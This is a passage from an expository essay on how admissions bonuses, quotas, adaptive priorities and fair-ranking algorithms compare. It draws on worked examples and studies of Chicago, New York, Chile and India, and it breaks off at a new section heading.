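*Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions* (Weitzman 2019) gives the rule in terms of slopes and extends it to jurisdictions whose pollution affects one another. A price, such as a bonus, works better when the marginal benefit changes more slowly than the marginal cost, and a quantity, such as a quota, works better when it changes faster. In the admissions model, the benefit of another minority student falls at the rate γβ. The cost in points rises at the rate 1/κ, because the school has to go further down the minority list. With the numbers above, 1/κ is 3.3, so a bonus works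 better at β = 4, where γβ is 2, and a quota works better at β = 10, where γβ is 5.

### A bonus that shrinks as the group fills places

A regulator can publish a schedule that offers a high price for the first units and lower prices for later ones, instead of fixing a single price or quantity. Çelebi and Flynn propose the equivalent for admissions, an adaptive priority. The school gives members of a group a bonus that shrinks as more of them are admitted, following a schedule it publishes in advance.

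Suppose the school with twelve applicants would give up 10 points to admit a first A applicant, 8 for a second, 6 for a third and 4 for a fourth. It publishes these numbers as its schedule and then selects as follows:

1. It ranks the applicants within each group by raw score.
2. For each applicant, it counts the higher scorers in the same group.
3. It adds the bonus that the schedule gives for that count. An A applicant with one higher scorer in group A gets 8 points.
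4. It sorts everyone by adjusted score and admits from the top until the places run out.

In the weak year, the A scores of 80, 73, 68 and 62 become 90, 81, 74 and 66. The second A applicant, with 81, passes the B applicant with 80, so two A applicants get in, the same number as under the reserve. In the strong year, the A scores become 102, 93, 86 and 78. The third A applicant, with 86, passes the B applicant with 84, so three A applicants get in, the same number as under the bonus.

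The adaptive priority does 1 point better over the two years than the 5-point bonus and 2 points better than the reserve, counting both the scores and the value the school puts on each A applicant. A flat bonus of 8 points would select the same people as the adaptive priority in both years, but the school would need a forecast of the scores to know to choose 8 instead of 5. The adaptive priority needs no forecast because its schedule depends only on what the school values.

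In Çelebi and Flynn's model, the best schedule gives a minority applicant a bonus of γ(1 − βy) when *y* others in the group score higher. At β = 4, it admits 135 minority students per thousand applicants when ω is 0.78 and about 128 when ω is 0.82. The number admitted still responds to scores, but it varies less than under the flat bonus, which admits 137 and 125 respectively.

Flat bonuses and quotas are both special cases of an adaptive priority. A flat bonus stays the same however many members of a group have been admitted, while a quota filled first guarantees admission up to a set number and then gives no advantage. An adaptive priority can also combine the two, for example by guaranteeing places to the first few members of a group, giving the next few a modest bonus, and giving the rest nothing.

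Çelebi and Flynn prove that the right schedule gives the best possible selection for every pool of applicants. A flat bonus can do this only if the school values each additional member of the group equally, however many it has already admitted. A quota can do it only if the school fills the reserved places first, puts reaching a target number of group members above any difference in scores, and sees no value in exceeding that target. In the newer version of *Adaptive Priority Mechanisms*, Çelebi and Flynn (2025) state that adaptive priorities are the only rules that achieve the best selection in hindsight.

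If a school can say how many points another member of a group is worth, it should admit that person whenever their score plus those points beats the next rival's. Çelebi and Flynn describe their result as "fundamentally simple" and compare it to the way a consumer balances spending on different goods. The result requires that the school can judge scores and diversity separately and then combine them, and many schools may be unable to state their preferences so exactly. The proof also shows only that other rules fail for some pools, which Çelebi and Flynn construct for the purpose, and not that the losses are large in practice.

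The method extends to several schools. If each school uses its own best schedule, deferred acceptance produces a stable match, and students have no reason to misstate their preferences. In a large enough market, this is the only stable match. But a flat bonus is a special case of an adaptive priority, so an adaptive priority can still set off the chain of displacements that hurt Bea. The stable match is also generally not the best one for the schools as a group.

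### A test on Chicago's data

Çelebi and Flynn estimated the possible gain from an adaptive priority by applying it to Payton's applications from 2013 to 2017, after the reserve for each tier had risen to 17.5%.

To estimate what Chicago wanted, they first assumed that the city cares about the average score of those admitted and dislikes any departure from an equal 25% share for each tier. They then calculated how strong that dislike would have to be for reserves of 17.5% to be the best choice, given the five pools. By this estimate, the city considers a tier share that is 10 percentage points too high or too low about as bad as a fall of 1.6 points in the average score, on Chicago's 900-point scale. It considers a departure twice as large more than four times as bad.

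The resulting schedule is the same for every tier:

| Tier's share of those admitted so far | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% | 30% | 35% | 40% | 45% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus points | 128 | 108 | 90 | 74 | 58 | 39 | 20 | 0 |

A tier 1 applicant would get 90 points if tier 1 held 20% of the places, while a tier 4 applicant would get 20 points if tier 4 held 40%. The 70-point difference arises only because tier 1 applicants have won fewer places. Çelebi and Flynn think treating the tiers symmetrically could make affirmative action more acceptable to the public, but they did not test this.

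They measured the results in points of average score:

| Rule | Estimated value to the city |
|---|---|
| 15% reserved for each tier (before 2012) | 873.9 |
| 17.5% reserved for each tier | 874.8 |
| Adaptive priority | 876.9 |

The adaptive priority gains 2.1 points over the existing reserve, which is 2.3 times the gain from the 2012 reform. This is equivalent to removing 37.5% of the estimated 5.6-point loss from unequal representation under the existing reserve. To get the same benefit by improving balance alone, the school would have to replace about nine tier 4 students with tier 1 students each year.

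The adaptive priority does not make that replacement. It admits fewer students from both tier 1 and tier 4 and more from tier 3, whose applicants had high scores relative to the number of places they had. A city that mainly wanted to help its poorest neighbourhoods might consider this a step backwards.

The 37.5% figure depends heavily on the assumed preferences. If the city minds only when a tier has too few places, the gain falls to 9.7% of the estimated loss. If it minds both too few and too many, but to different degrees, the gain is 8.7%. When Çelebi and Flynn assumed that Chicago had chosen one size for all four reserves instead of setting each separately, the gain was at least 26.2%.

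More fundamentally, the existing policy may not reveal Chicago's preferences. Chicago may have settled on 17.5% as a political compromise, and one of its main aims was racial diversity, which the tiers capture only indirectly. The comparison also uses a reserve that fills open places first, which cannot be the best choice under uncertainty according to Çelebi and Flynn's own theory, so changing the filling order alone might achieve some of the gain. The exercise is good evidence that an adaptive priority is workable, but weak evidence of how much Chicago would benefit.

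### Misjudging how many will get in

A school may also misjudge how far down its list it will admit students. In New York's high school match, for example, this depends on which schools students prefer and how other schools rank those students. A bonus that produces parity among the top 5% of applicants may not do so among the top 30%.

Suppose scores in both groups follow a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 10 points in group B and 8 in group A, and group A's average is 5 points lower. To admit the top 5% of each group, the school needs to give group A a bonus of 8.3 points. If the school instead admits 30% of group B, the same bonus admits 40% of group A. Admitting 30% of both groups would require a bonus of 6 points. A quota set as a percentage of places adjusts automatically to the number of places.

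Gale and Marian set bonuses for New York students assuming that a school would admit 5%. The bonuses worked well when the share admitted was near 5% and less well further away. For schools that cannot predict the share they will admit, Gale and Marian propose choosing the bonuses that give the lowest average disparity over many possible cut-offs, with more weight on those near the top of the list. Bonuses chosen this way reduced disparity at most cut-offs but increased it at 5%.

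Their bonuses worked almost as well on the next year's students. They chose the bonuses using about 80,000 seventh-graders from 2016–17 and applied them to a similar number from 2017–18, selecting the top 5% each time. In the second year, the bonuses cut a combined measure of disparity across four kinds of disadvantage from 0.37 to 0.034, compared with 0.023 in the year used to set them. But this was a citywide pool, and a single school or degree programme has far fewer applicants.

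### Setting a bonus from past years

Small programmes are much less predictable. Hertweck, Castillo and Mathioudakis (2022), in *Designing Affirmative Action Policies under Uncertainty*, studied Chile's central admission system, in which about 60,000 students applied to some 1,500 university programmes in 2017. Each year, 8% to 10% of programmes had a gap of more than 10 percentage points between the admission rates of two groups. But the gap at any one programme varied so much from year to year that guessing zero was more accurate than using the previous year's figure.

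The researchers compared several ways of setting a bonus before the applicants are known. For each programme, they found the best bonus for each of several possible pools and averaged those bonuses. They judged bonuses by the formula given earlier, which weighs the average score against the gap in admission rates. Some pools were real ones from the past one, three or five years. Others came from a computer model that used the previous year's data to estimate how likely each student was to apply to each programme.

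These were the results for gender in 2016, averaged over all programmes:

| Basis for the bonus | Average bonus | Spread between programmes (standard deviation) | Change in the gap, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last year | 2.32 | 6.95 | +0.36 |
| Last five years | 1.53 | 3.19 | +0.10 |
| 200 simulated pools | 0.92 | 2.63 | −0.14 |
| Best in hindsight | 2.19 | 6.18 | about −2 |

Last year's bonus was about the right size on average, but it often went to the wrong programmes, so it widened the gap overall. Averaging over more pools produced smaller, steadier bonuses that did less harm. The changes are small partly because most programmes had more places than applicants, which leaves a bonus little effect.

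Hertweck's earlier thesis with the same title (2020) also found that the simulated pools led to more cautious bonuses, which widened the gap less often. But the later study found that a five-year average did about as well, so Hertweck and colleagues recommend the average for programmes with enough records and the simulation for newer ones.

They also advise using bonuses sparingly, for programmes where the same group has been behind for several years. In 2016, 34 programmes met their test for a persistent income gap. A bonus based on the past five years narrowed the gap at these programmes by an average of 5.9 percentage points, compared with 3.3 for a bonus based on the previous year alone.

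A bonus based on five years of past data can still be too large. At one of Chile's most prestigious medical programmes, women's admission rate in 2016 would have been only 0.4 percentage points below men's without a bonus. A bonus based on the previous five years would have put it 11.9 points above men's and raised women's share of places from 60% to 78%. One of the two simulations gave the same result.

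Hertweck and colleagues say that quotas and bonuses remain equivalent when the applicant pool is uncertain, because every possible pool has a quota that matches a given bonus. But the matching quota differs from pool to pool, and a school that announces its quota in advance has to choose one before it knows the pool. If the school wants only equal admission rates, it can announce that each group will get places in proportion to its share of the applicants, without having to forecast the pool.

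Such a quota puts no limit on how far scores might fall in an unusual year. With a bonus of *b* points, the average score of those admitted can fall by at most *b* because, as Hertweck and colleagues point out, the bonus can replace an applicant only with someone who scored at most *b* points lower.

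## What if applicants belong to several disadvantaged groups?

Some low-income pupils also have a disability. A school that reserves places for both groups has to decide whether such a pupil fills one reserved place or two, and a school that gives bonuses instead has to decide whether the pupil gets one bonus or both. These decisions are closely related mathematically.

### One place or two

Suppose group A in the earlier example is the low-income applicants. Three of the twelve applicants have a disability: one in group A, who scored 79, and two in group B, who scored 77 and 66. The school reserves two of its six places for low-income applicants and one for applicants with a disability.

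Under one-to-all counting, each person admitted counts towards every group they belong to. The applicant with 79 fills both the second low-income place and the disability place. Under one-to-one counting, each person counts towards only one group, so the school needs three people to fill the three reserved places.

| Rule | Scores of those admitted | Total score | People from either group |
|---|---|---|---|
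| Single list, no reserves | 95, 91, 88, 86, 84, 80 | 524 | 1 |
| One-to-all counting | 95, 91, 88, 86, 84, 79 | 523 | 2 |
| One-to-one counting | 95, 91, 88, 86, 79, 77 | 516 | 3 |

Both counting rules require at least two low-income people and at least one with a disability. With two groups, the only difference is that one-to-one counting also requires at least three different people from the two groups combined.

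Under one-to-one counting, the school also has to decide which group each person counts towards. If it fills the disability place first, that place goes to the applicant with 79, and the low-income places go to the applicants with 86 and 74. This lowers the total score to 513 without filling any more reserved places. Filling the low-income places first can also cause a problem. If the applicant with 79 were the only one with a disability, they would take a low-income place that the applicant with 74 could have filled, and the disability place would stay empty.

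Sönmez and Yenmez (2021), in *Can Economic Theory Be Informative for the Judiciary*, use examples like these to argue against any fixed order of groups. They propose this procedure instead:

1. Admit the highest scorer who qualifies for any reserved place.
2. Look for the next highest scorer whose admission would increase the number of reserved places the school can fill. People already admitted can switch from one group's places to another's to make room.
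3. Repeat until nobody can increase that number, then fill the remaining places by score.

In the example, the procedure first admits the applicants with 86, 79 and 77, then those with 95, 91 and 88. Sönmez and Yenmez prove that the highest-scoring person the procedure admits scores at least as high as the highest-scoring person admitted under any other rule that fills as many reserved places. The same holds for the second-highest scorer, and so on down the list.

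More strangely, under one-to-all counting an applicant can get in only because someone with a lower score also applied. Here, the applicant with 79 fills a low-income place and the disability place at once, which leaves room for the B applicant with 84. If the applicant with 79 had not applied, the school would have needed the applicants with 86 and 74 for the low-income places and the one with 77 for the disability place, and it would have rejected the B applicant.

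This is a problem for deferred acceptance, because a school cannot take back someone it has already rejected. Sönmez and Yenmez prefer one-to-one counting for this reason, and because many Indian authorities announce a separate number of posts for each group, which implies one-to-one counting.

### Groups within groups

India has faced this problem on a large scale. It reserves posts for disadvantaged castes and classes, and also guarantees a minimum number of posts to groups such as women and people with disabilities. These guarantees are called horizontal reservations because they apply within each caste category and within the open posts. Indian law does not specify how to count someone who qualifies for two of them. As of 2021, Sönmez and Yenmez had found no official rule that clearly used one-to-all counting. Aygün and Turhan's *Affirmative Action in India with Hierarchical Reservations*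 (2019, revised November 2026) reports that authorities use both methods and that the state of Odisha requires one-to-all counting.

Aygün and Turhan focus on groups that lie inside other groups. A 2016 law reserves 4% of government jobs for people with disabilities, including 1% for people with blindness or low vision and 1% for people who are deaf or hard of hearing. With only the overall 4% and the blindness reservation in place, an employer with 100 posts needs five people with disabilities under one-to-one counting. Under one-to-all counting it needs four, at least one of whom must be blind or have low vision. Adding the reservation for people who are deaf or hard of hearing raises the one-to-one total to six, but the one-to-all total stays at four.

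For nested groups, Aygün and Turhan propose filling the guarantees for the narrowest groups first. The employer selects the highest-scoring blind applicant, counts that person towards the wider disability guarantee too, fills the rest of that guarantee with the highest-scoring remaining applicants with disabilities, and fills the other posts by score. They prove that this gives the best possible scores under one-to-all counting, in the same position-by-position sense as Sönmez and Yenmez's result. Because any selection that satisfies one-to-one counting also satisfies one-to-all counting, their rule does at least as well on scores as any one-to-one rule.

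Aygün and Turhan describe the choice as a trade-off in which one-to-one counting gives more representation and one-to-all counting gives more weight to merit. But for nested groups, the trade-off is about the size of the quota. Guarantees of four and one under one-to-one counting have the same effect as guarantees of five and one under one-to-all counting, so an authority that wants five people with disabilities can reserve five posts. Aygün and Turhan think the law implies one-to-all counting because it describes the 1% as part of the 4%.

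Low-income pupils and pupils with disabilities can overlap, but neither group contains the other. Aygün and Turhan prove that with such overlaps, one-to-all counting can produce the side effect described above, and that in some cases with two institutions no stable match exists. This does not happen for every set of quotas or applicants, and they do not estimate how common it is. A single school choosing from a known list can use one-to-all counting without this difficulty.

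### From minimums to bonuses

With one group, a school can replace a quota with a bonus. To see what happens with two, suppose a school wants the highest total score that still meets a minimum for each group, using one-to-all counting. Let *s*ᵢ be applicant *i*'s score, and let *x*ᵢ be 1 if the school admits that applicant and 0 if it does not. *L*ᵢ is 1 for low-income applicants and *D*ᵢ is 1 for applicants with a disability; otherwise they are 0. With *k* places and minimums of *p* and *q*, the school's problem is:

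maximize Σ *s*ᵢ*x*ᵢ

subject to Σ *x*ᵢ = *k*, Σ *L*ᵢ*x*ᵢ ≥ *p* and Σ *D*ᵢ*x*ᵢ ≥ *q*

The standard way to solve such a problem is to replace each condition with a price, known as a Lagrange multiplier. The school credits itself with *a* points for each low-income person it admits and *d* points for each person with a disability, and it charges itself *t* points for each place it uses. Leaving out constants, it now maximizes:

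Σ (*s*ᵢ + *aL*ᵢ + *dD*ᵢ − *t*) *x*ᵢ

The solution is to admit everyone for whom the expression in brackets is positive and reject everyone for whom it is negative. This means the school adds *a* points to the scores of low-income applicants and *d* points to those of applicants with a disability, then admits everyone above a cut-off of *t*. With the right values of *a*, *d* and *t*, this solves the original problem, except that the school may have to choose among applicants who tie at the cut-off. If a group would exceed its minimum without help, its bonus is zero.

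In the example, a bonus of two points for each group is enough to admit the same six people as one-to-all counting. The applicant with 79 gets both bonuses and rises to 83, passing the B applicant with 80. The applicant with 77 rises only to 79 and stays out.

The same method works for one-to-one counting, except that someone in both groups gets the larger of the two bonuses instead of their sum, because each person can fill only one reserved place. In the example, a single nine-point bonus for anyone in either or both groups admits the same six people as one-to-one counting. *Properties of Path-Independent Choice Correspondences and Their Applications* (2025) uses a similar idea to analyse Sönmez and Yenmez's procedure. It adds a very large number to a student's value in a reserved place and nothing in an open one, and each student can occupy only one place.

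So one-to-all counting corresponds to bonuses that add up, and one-to-one counting to a single bonus for each person.

Suitable bonuses always exist when there are two groups. With three or more overlapping groups, the calculation sometimes admits half of one applicant and half of another. The number of applicants split this way is never more than the number of groups plus one, and they all tie at the cut-off. A large school can therefore ignore the problem, but a programme with ten places might have to decide a few cases by hand.

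### What additive bonuses cannot do

Two additive bonuses create four cut-offs on the original scores:

| Applicant | Score needed |
|---|---|
| Neither low-income nor disabled | *t* |
| Low-income only | *t* − *a* |
| Disability only | *t* − *d* |
| Both | *t* − *a* − *d* |

Suppose a school adds a fixed number of points for membership in each of two disadvantaged groups. The cut-off for applicants in both groups must then equal the sum of the two single-group cut-offs minus the cut-off for applicants in neither group. A school with a separate quota for each of the four combinations of group membership has no such restriction.

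For example, suppose a school wants to admit the top tenth of each combination of groups. The cutoff is 90 for applicants in neither group, 84 for those who are only low-income and 80 for those who only have a disability. The bonuses must then be 6 points for low income and 10 for disability, so applicants in both groups get 16 points and need a score of 74. This admits too many of them if their top tenth starts at 78, and too few if the two disadvantages compound each other and it starts at 70.

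A third bonus for applicants in both groups, added to the other two, would solve this. It would be −4 points in the first case and +4 in the second. But the number of bonuses grows quickly with the number of characteristics. With four yes-or-no characteristics, a school would need 15 bonuses to set every combination's cut-off freely, compared with four if the bonuses are simply added together. Separate quotas for each combination have a similar problem, because some combinations are tiny. A combination that makes up 0.5% of applicants would be due half a place at a school with 100 places.

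Minimums for each characteristic have the opposite weakness. A school with 100 places could meet minimums of 50 girls and 50 low-income pupils by admitting 50 better-off girls and 50 low-income boys, leaving no places for low-income girls. *A Tutorial On Intersectionality in Fair Rankings* (2025) notes that most fair-ranking methods neglect such combinations. In *Generalizing Fair Top-k Selection*, Cai (2026) treats a combination, such as Black women, as an additional group with its own minimum and maximum.

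Mathioudakis and colleagues, who proved that bonuses and quotas are equivalent for a single group, add that the equivalence extends to several attributes but omit the proof. Whether this is right depends on the kind of quota:

- Any set of bonuses has matching quotas. The school can count how many people the bonuses admit from each combination and reserve that many places for it.
- Additive bonuses cannot match every set of quotas for combinations, because of the restriction on the fourth cut-off.
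- They can match minimums for each attribute, provided that the school uses one-to-all counting and picks the highest-scoring selection that meets them. The minimums alone do not determine who gets in.

The chart by Mathioudakis and colleagues shows one quota for each attribute, so they probably meant the third case. The claim is essentially correct in that case.

The Chilean results also show why a school should set its bonuses together. The best bonuses for each attribute alone were 30 points for low income, 35 for having attended a public school and 9.4 for women. When all three were set together, they fell to 16, 26 and 7. Many low-income applicants went to public schools, so a bonus for either disadvantage also raised the scores of many applicants with the other. With the bonuses set together, an applicant gets 42 points for having both disadvantages, instead of the 65 from adding the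 separate bonuses. For scale, the best applicant scored about 833 and the last one admitted between 722 and 733.

### Finding the bonuses for New York

Bonuses interact, so a school cannot calculate each one separately, and trying every combination would be slow. Gale and Marian's Disparity Compensation Algorithm finds them by repeated small corrections. They tested it on the New York data described earlier, using a score that gives 55% of the weight to school grades and 45% to state tests in maths and English. They considered four characteristics: low income, learning English, receiving special education, and the share of pupils with economic need at the pupil's school. The algorithm works as follows:

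1. Start with a random bonus for each characteristic.
2. Draw a random sample of 500 pupils, add the current bonuses to their scores and select the top 5%.
3. Calculate the disparity for each characteristic in this sample.
4. Adjust each bonus in the opposite direction, by the disparity times a step size. If low-income pupils make up 30% of the sample and 20% of those selected, the disparity is −0.1, and a step size of 0.2 raises their bonus by 0.02 points. Replace any negative bonus with zero.
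5. Repeat with new samples, 100 times with a step size of 1 and then 100 times with a step size of 0.1.
6. Run 100 more rounds with a method called Adam, which adjusts the step size separately for each bonus. Average the bonuses from these rounds and round them to the nearest half point.

The last step matters because the samples are small. Selecting 5% of 500 pupils leaves 25, slightly below Gale and Marian's rule of thumb of 30 for a reliable average. Without the refinement, the combined disparity for the following year's pupils was 0.06 instead of 0.034.

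For those pupils, the results for each characteristic were:

| Characteristic | Bonus | Disparity before | Disparity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low income | 1 | −0.240 | −0.010 |
| Learning English | 11.5 | −0.105 | −0.017 |
| Economic need at the pupil's school | 12 × share in need | −0.179 | +0.005 |
| Special education | 12 | −0.191 | −0.028 |
| All four combined | | 0.37 | 0.034 |

The combined figure is the square root of the sum of the four squared disparities, so gaps in opposite directions cannot cancel out.

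The bonus for low income is only one point, although low-income pupils had the largest disparity. Gale and Marian suggest that the school measure already accounts for much of their disadvantage. A low-income pupil at a school where 80% of pupils are in need gets 1 + 9.6 = 10.6 points, while a better-off pupil at a school where 20% are in need gets 2.4. In a version of the algorithm designed for many possible cut-offs, the low-income bonus was 2 points with the school measure and 5 points without it. The size of a single bonus is therefore a poor measure of how disadvantaged a group is.

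The exact values are also somewhat arbitrary. Gale and Marian report another set of bonuses for the same 5% target, with 13 points for special education, 10.5 for learning English and 1.5 for low income. A school that wants a smaller intervention can halve all the bonuses, which removes about half the disparity.

Disparity jumps each time one pupil replaces another, so ordinary slope-based methods do not work. Gale and Marian analyze a version of the algorithm that uses all the data at once. They prove that if replacing a selected pupil with a rejected one would reduce the combined disparity, the next step raises the rejected pupil's score relative to the selected one's. This shows that each step moves in a sensible direction, but not that the algorithm ends with the best bonuses.

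The multiplier argument gives a stronger reason to expect good results. Step 4 is a standard way to find the multipliers in that problem. It raises the multiplier for a minimum that the selection misses and lowers the multiplier for one that it exceeds. If the minimums are set at parity and the bonuses settle, they select the highest-scoring group of pupils that meets all four minimums, apart from sampling error, rounding and ties.

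Gale and Marian measured each characteristic separately, so their results do not show that every combination of characteristics reached parity. English learners in special education, for instance, could be over-represented or under-represented without affecting the table. These students get at least 23.5 points, and whether that is too much depends on whether the effects of the two disadvantages add together.

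Bonuses also work less smoothly when there are only a few possible scores. Gale and Marian tried the algorithm on COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending on a ten-point scale. The bonuses still reduced racial disparity considerably, but the disparity changed sharply whenever the selected group expanded to include people with the next score.

### Minimums at every rank

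Some selectors also need to rank the people they choose. A recruiter may read only the first page of search results, so it matters how high each group's members appear. In a 2017 search for economists on XING, a job site used mostly in German-speaking countries, women made up 27% of the top 40 results but only 10% of the top 10.

Zehlike, Hajian and colleagues (2017), in *FA\*IR*, designed an algorithm that sets a minimum for every position on the list. The user chooses a target share for the protected group. At each position, the algorithm compares the number of group members so far with the number that random draws at that share would produce, and it allows a shortfall only if chance could plausibly explain it. For a target of 60% and a significance level of 10%, the list needs at least one group member in the top three, two in the top five and three in the top seven. The algorithm then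 builds the list from the top:

1. If the next position would fall below the minimum, add the best remaining member of the protected group.
2. Otherwise, add the best remaining candidate from either group.

With these minimums, the twelve applicants from the earlier example produce a top six of 95, 91, 86, 88, 79 and 84. These are the same six people as under a reserve of two places for group A, but two A applicants appear ahead of B applicants with higher scores. With a target of 50%, the minimum for the top six is only one, so the list does not change. FA\*IR is therefore much more lenient than a quota when few places are available. Because it tests every position, a fair list has many chances to fail by accident, so Zehlike and colleagues use a stricter significance level for each test, which lowers the minimums and makes FA\*IR even more lenient in practice.

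For a single disadvantaged group, Mathioudakis and colleagues found that FA\*IR and bonuses offered the same trade-offs between students' later performance and disparity. Both methods take the best members of each group, so they can select the same people. They can rank those people differently, but the order doesn't matter if a university only needs to decide whom to admit.

Zehlike, Sühr and colleagues (2022) extended the method to several groups in *Fair Top-k Ranking with multiple protected groups*. Each group gets its own target, and the table of minimums becomes a branching tree because a list can satisfy several targets in more than one way (*Fairness in Ranking*, a 2021 survey). The extended method requires groups that do not overlap, so a user has to treat each combination of characteristics as a separate group.

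In *Ranking with Fairness Constraints*, Celis, Straszak and Vishnoi (2017) let each person belong to several groups. The user sets the minimum and maximum number of people from each group by each position in the ranking, and the goal is to find the most valuable ranking within those limits. If each person belongs to at most one group, an algorithm can find that ranking exactly in reasonable time. If people can belong to three or more, even finding out whether any ranking meets the limits is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case.

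Celis and colleagues therefore offer a fast approximation for problems that have only maximums. If nobody has more than Δ characteristics, the result is guaranteed to have at least 1/(Δ + 2) of the best possible value and to include at most twice the number each maximum allows. The method also needs plenty of suitable candidates. With four characteristics, the guarantee is only a sixth of the best value, and 40 people could be admitted under a cap of 20. Celis and colleagues expect much better results in practice, because the worst cases depend on unusually valuable candidates with many characteristics. A school's task is also easier if it does not need a ranked list. Four yes-or-no characteristics produce only 16 kinds of applicant, and the school only has to decide how many of each to admit.

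### Testing bonuses against the alternatives

Gale and Marian compared their bonuses with the multi-group version of FA\*IR. That version was too slow to run on the full data, so they used one school district with 2,500 pupils. They left out the school measure and, on the advice of the method's designers, protected the three most disadvantaged combinations of the other characteristics.

| Characteristic | Disparity with no correction | With bonuses | With multi-group FA\*IR |
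|---|---|---|---|
| Low income | −0.262 | 0.009 | −0.084 |
| Learning English | −0.036 | −0.011 | −0.036 |
| Special education | −0.179 | 0.001 | −0.052 |

The bonuses came closer to parity on all three characteristics, but the test favoured them. Gale and Marian chose the bonuses to minimize the same measure of disparity that the test used, while FA\*IR allows shortfalls that chance could explain and, in this test, protected only three combinations. The comparison is better evidence about speed and convenience than about which method is fairer.

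They also tested the approximation by Celis and colleagues. They used the disparity achieved with the bonuses to set its limits, then compared how much each method changed the original ranking. The results were very similar, as expected from the multiplier argument. Both methods took about 30 seconds to select 5% of pupils, but the approximation took about 30 minutes to select 30%. It also requires the actual list of applicants, whereas a school can publish bonuses beforehand.

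Their comparison with quotas is the least informative, because they tested only a single quota covering all kinds of disadvantage. Such a quota has one number to adjust, while the bonuses have four. The quota reduced disparity by less than the bonuses did, which is a reasonable criticism of the single quotas used in New York and many other places. Since 70% of the city's pupils count as low-income, a school could fill such a quota without admitting any English learners or pupils in special education.

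A fairer comparison would set bonuses against a separate minimum for each characteristic, with each pupil counted toward every group they belong to (one-to-all counting). Gale and Marian reject multiple quotas as cumbersome because the school has to decide how to count pupils who belong to several groups. But adding bonuses together already corresponds to one-to-all counting. If both methods used the same known list of pupils and aimed for parity, they would select almost the same people. On the following year's list, minimums based on each group's share of the new applicants would remove the under-representation automatically, while the bonuses left a small disparity.

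### Fair weights for several groups

A selector who does not want to use group membership when scoring applicants can change the weights in the scoring formula instead. *Finding a Fair Scoring Function for Top-k Selection* (2025) searches for weights that are close to the original ones and give one group an acceptable share of the selected applicants. Cai's 2026 paper extends the search to several groups and looks for the weights that change the original scoring least.

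Cai gives the example of a college that admits 500 students, with equal weights for grades and SAT scores. It wants at least 200 women and 50 Black students but gets 150 and 30. If it is willing to move each weight by up to 0.05, it might find that 0.54 for grades and 0.46 for the SAT meets both targets. If no weights in that range work, the college would have to accept a larger change, such as 0.6 and 0.4. With two components, it has only one number to adjust, however many groups it wants to help. Bonuses are more flexible because each additional group adds another number to adjust.

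Cai also shows that ties matter more with several groups, because each choice among applicants tied at the cut-off changes several groups' totals at once. With many groups, finding a choice that meets every target is NP-hard even when the score has only two components, although it remains practical when there are few groups and few places. Cai counts a set of weights as fair if at least one way of breaking ties meets all the targets, so a college that uses those weights but breaks ties by lottery could still miss the targets.

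## How much does each cost in the quality of those selected?

Giving a group more places usually lowers the average score of those selected. How far it falls depends on how many extra places the group gets and how the school chooses who fills them. A quota and a flat bonus that admit the same number from a group select the same people, so the average score is the same. Some other rules admit that number but lower the average more. If the scores understate a group's ability, giving it more places can raise the quality of those selected.

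### What each extra place costs

In the example with twelve applicants, a quota or a bonus can give group A between one and four of the six places:

| Places for group A | Applicant added | Applicant displaced | Points lost in the swap | Mean score of those admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no policy) | | | | 87.3 |
| 2 | 79 | 80 | 1 | 87.2 |
| 3 | 74 | 84 | 10 | 85.5 |
| 4 | 68 | 88 | 20 | 82.2 |

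The second place loses the school almost no points because the two applicants have nearly the same score. Each further place loses more, since the school has to go further down group A's list and turn away a stronger B applicant. The smallest bonus that would cause a swap equals the points lost in it. A school that gives a 15-point bonus therefore makes every swap that loses less than 15 points and no others.

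In a large pool, each swap replaces an applicant with one whose score is lower by anywhere from almost nothing to the full bonus. The average score of those admitted therefore falls by roughly half the bonus times the share of places that go to different applicants. Suppose two groups of equal size have scores that follow bell curves of equal width, with averages half a standard deviation apart, and a school admits a tenth of all applicants. Group A, the lower-scoring group, gets 29% of the places from a single list. Raising its share to 50% lowers the average score of those admitted by about 0.05 standard deviations, or 5 points on a test with a standard deviation of 100. Going halfway to 50% lowers the average by only about a quarter as much.

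### Why other rules cost more

A school can reach a target with the smallest loss in total score by admitting the highest scorers from each group. Suppose it admits three A applicants but rejects another A applicant who scored higher than one of them. Swapping those two would raise the total score and keep the number of A applicants at three. The total is as high as the target allows only when no such swap is left in either group.

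Changing the weights of grades and test scores alters the order of applicants within each group, so the school does not admit the best of each group. In the next example, a school has two places, and grades and test scores predict later performance equally well.

| Applicant | Grades | Test | Predicted performance | Score with 70% for grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 90 | 94 | 92 | 91.2 |
| B2 | 82 | 94 | 88 | 85.6 |
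| A1 | 86 | 86 | 86 | 86.0 |
| A2 | 92 | 76 | 84 | 87.2 |

With equal weights, the school admits B1 and B2, whose predicted performance averages 90. A 3-point bonus for group A replaces B2 with A1, and the average falls to 89. Using the new weights instead replaces B2 with A2, and the average falls to 88. No choice of weights would admit A1, the stronger of the two A applicants.

*The Impact of Competition on Outcomes of Score-Based College Admissions* (2026) makes this point more generally. In a simplified model with one university, the average quality of those admitted is highest when the university weights each component by its true importance. Mathioudakis and colleagues prove that when a selector can give bonuses, the best policy is to keep the weights that best predict performance and add a bonus.

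The argument assumes that the school starts with the right weights, and many schools may not. The Chilean engineering school that Mathioudakis and colleagues studied gave 45% of the weight to mathematics and 30% to school grades, but the weights that best predicted first-year grades were 24% for mathematics and 48% for school grades. A school in this position could improve its predictions by reweighting, whether or not that helped disadvantaged applicants.

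### First-year grades in Chile

Most estimates of lost quality use admission scores, but a school presumably cares more about how its students do once they arrive. Mathioudakis and colleagues used the records of about 3,000 students admitted to the engineering degree between 2010 and 2014 to model how admission scores predict first-year grades. They then predicted grades for about 3,500 applicants who listed the degree among their choices in 2017, and used these predictions to compare the students whom different rules would admit.

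Bonuses and quotas practically eliminated the gaps in admission rates by income and by type of school, and they balanced predicted grades against those gaps better than new weights did. The best separate bonuses were 30 points for low income and 35 for public schooling, when admitted applicants' scores spanned about 100 points. Mathioudakis and colleagues plot the loss in predicted grades and describe it as "little". The rule of thumb above suggests why, since a 30-point bonus that changed who held a fifth of the places would lower the average admission score by about 3 points.

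The predictions depend only on scores, so they assume that a low-income student will earn the same grades as a richer student with equal scores. The records of admitted students did not include income, so this assumption could not be checked. A bonus also brings in students who score below the old cut-off, and the school had few or no such students on whom to base predictions. The study is fair evidence that moderate bonuses at a very selective programme reduce the quality of those admitted only slightly if the scores are equally accurate for everyone, but it cannot show whether the scores meet that condition.

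### Distance from the old ranking

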